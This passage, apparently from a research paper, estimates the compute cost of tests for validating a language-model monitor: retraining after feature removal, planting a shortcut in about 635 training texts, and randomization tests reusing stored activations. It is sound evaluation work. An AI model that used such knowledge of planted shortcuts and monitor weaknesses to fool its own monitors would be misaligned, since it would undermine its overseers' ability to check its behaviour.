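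Retraining after removal takes the most compute of these tests. With the 3,175 training texts that Kramár and colleagues used, nine levels of masking would take 28,575 runs of the language model, and repeating the recursive version from five random starts would take about 143,000. Planting a shortcut in the same training set would add only about 635 texts, so a developer could do it for each new version of a monitor. The developer could also run the randomization tests each time, since they can mostly reuse the stored activations.
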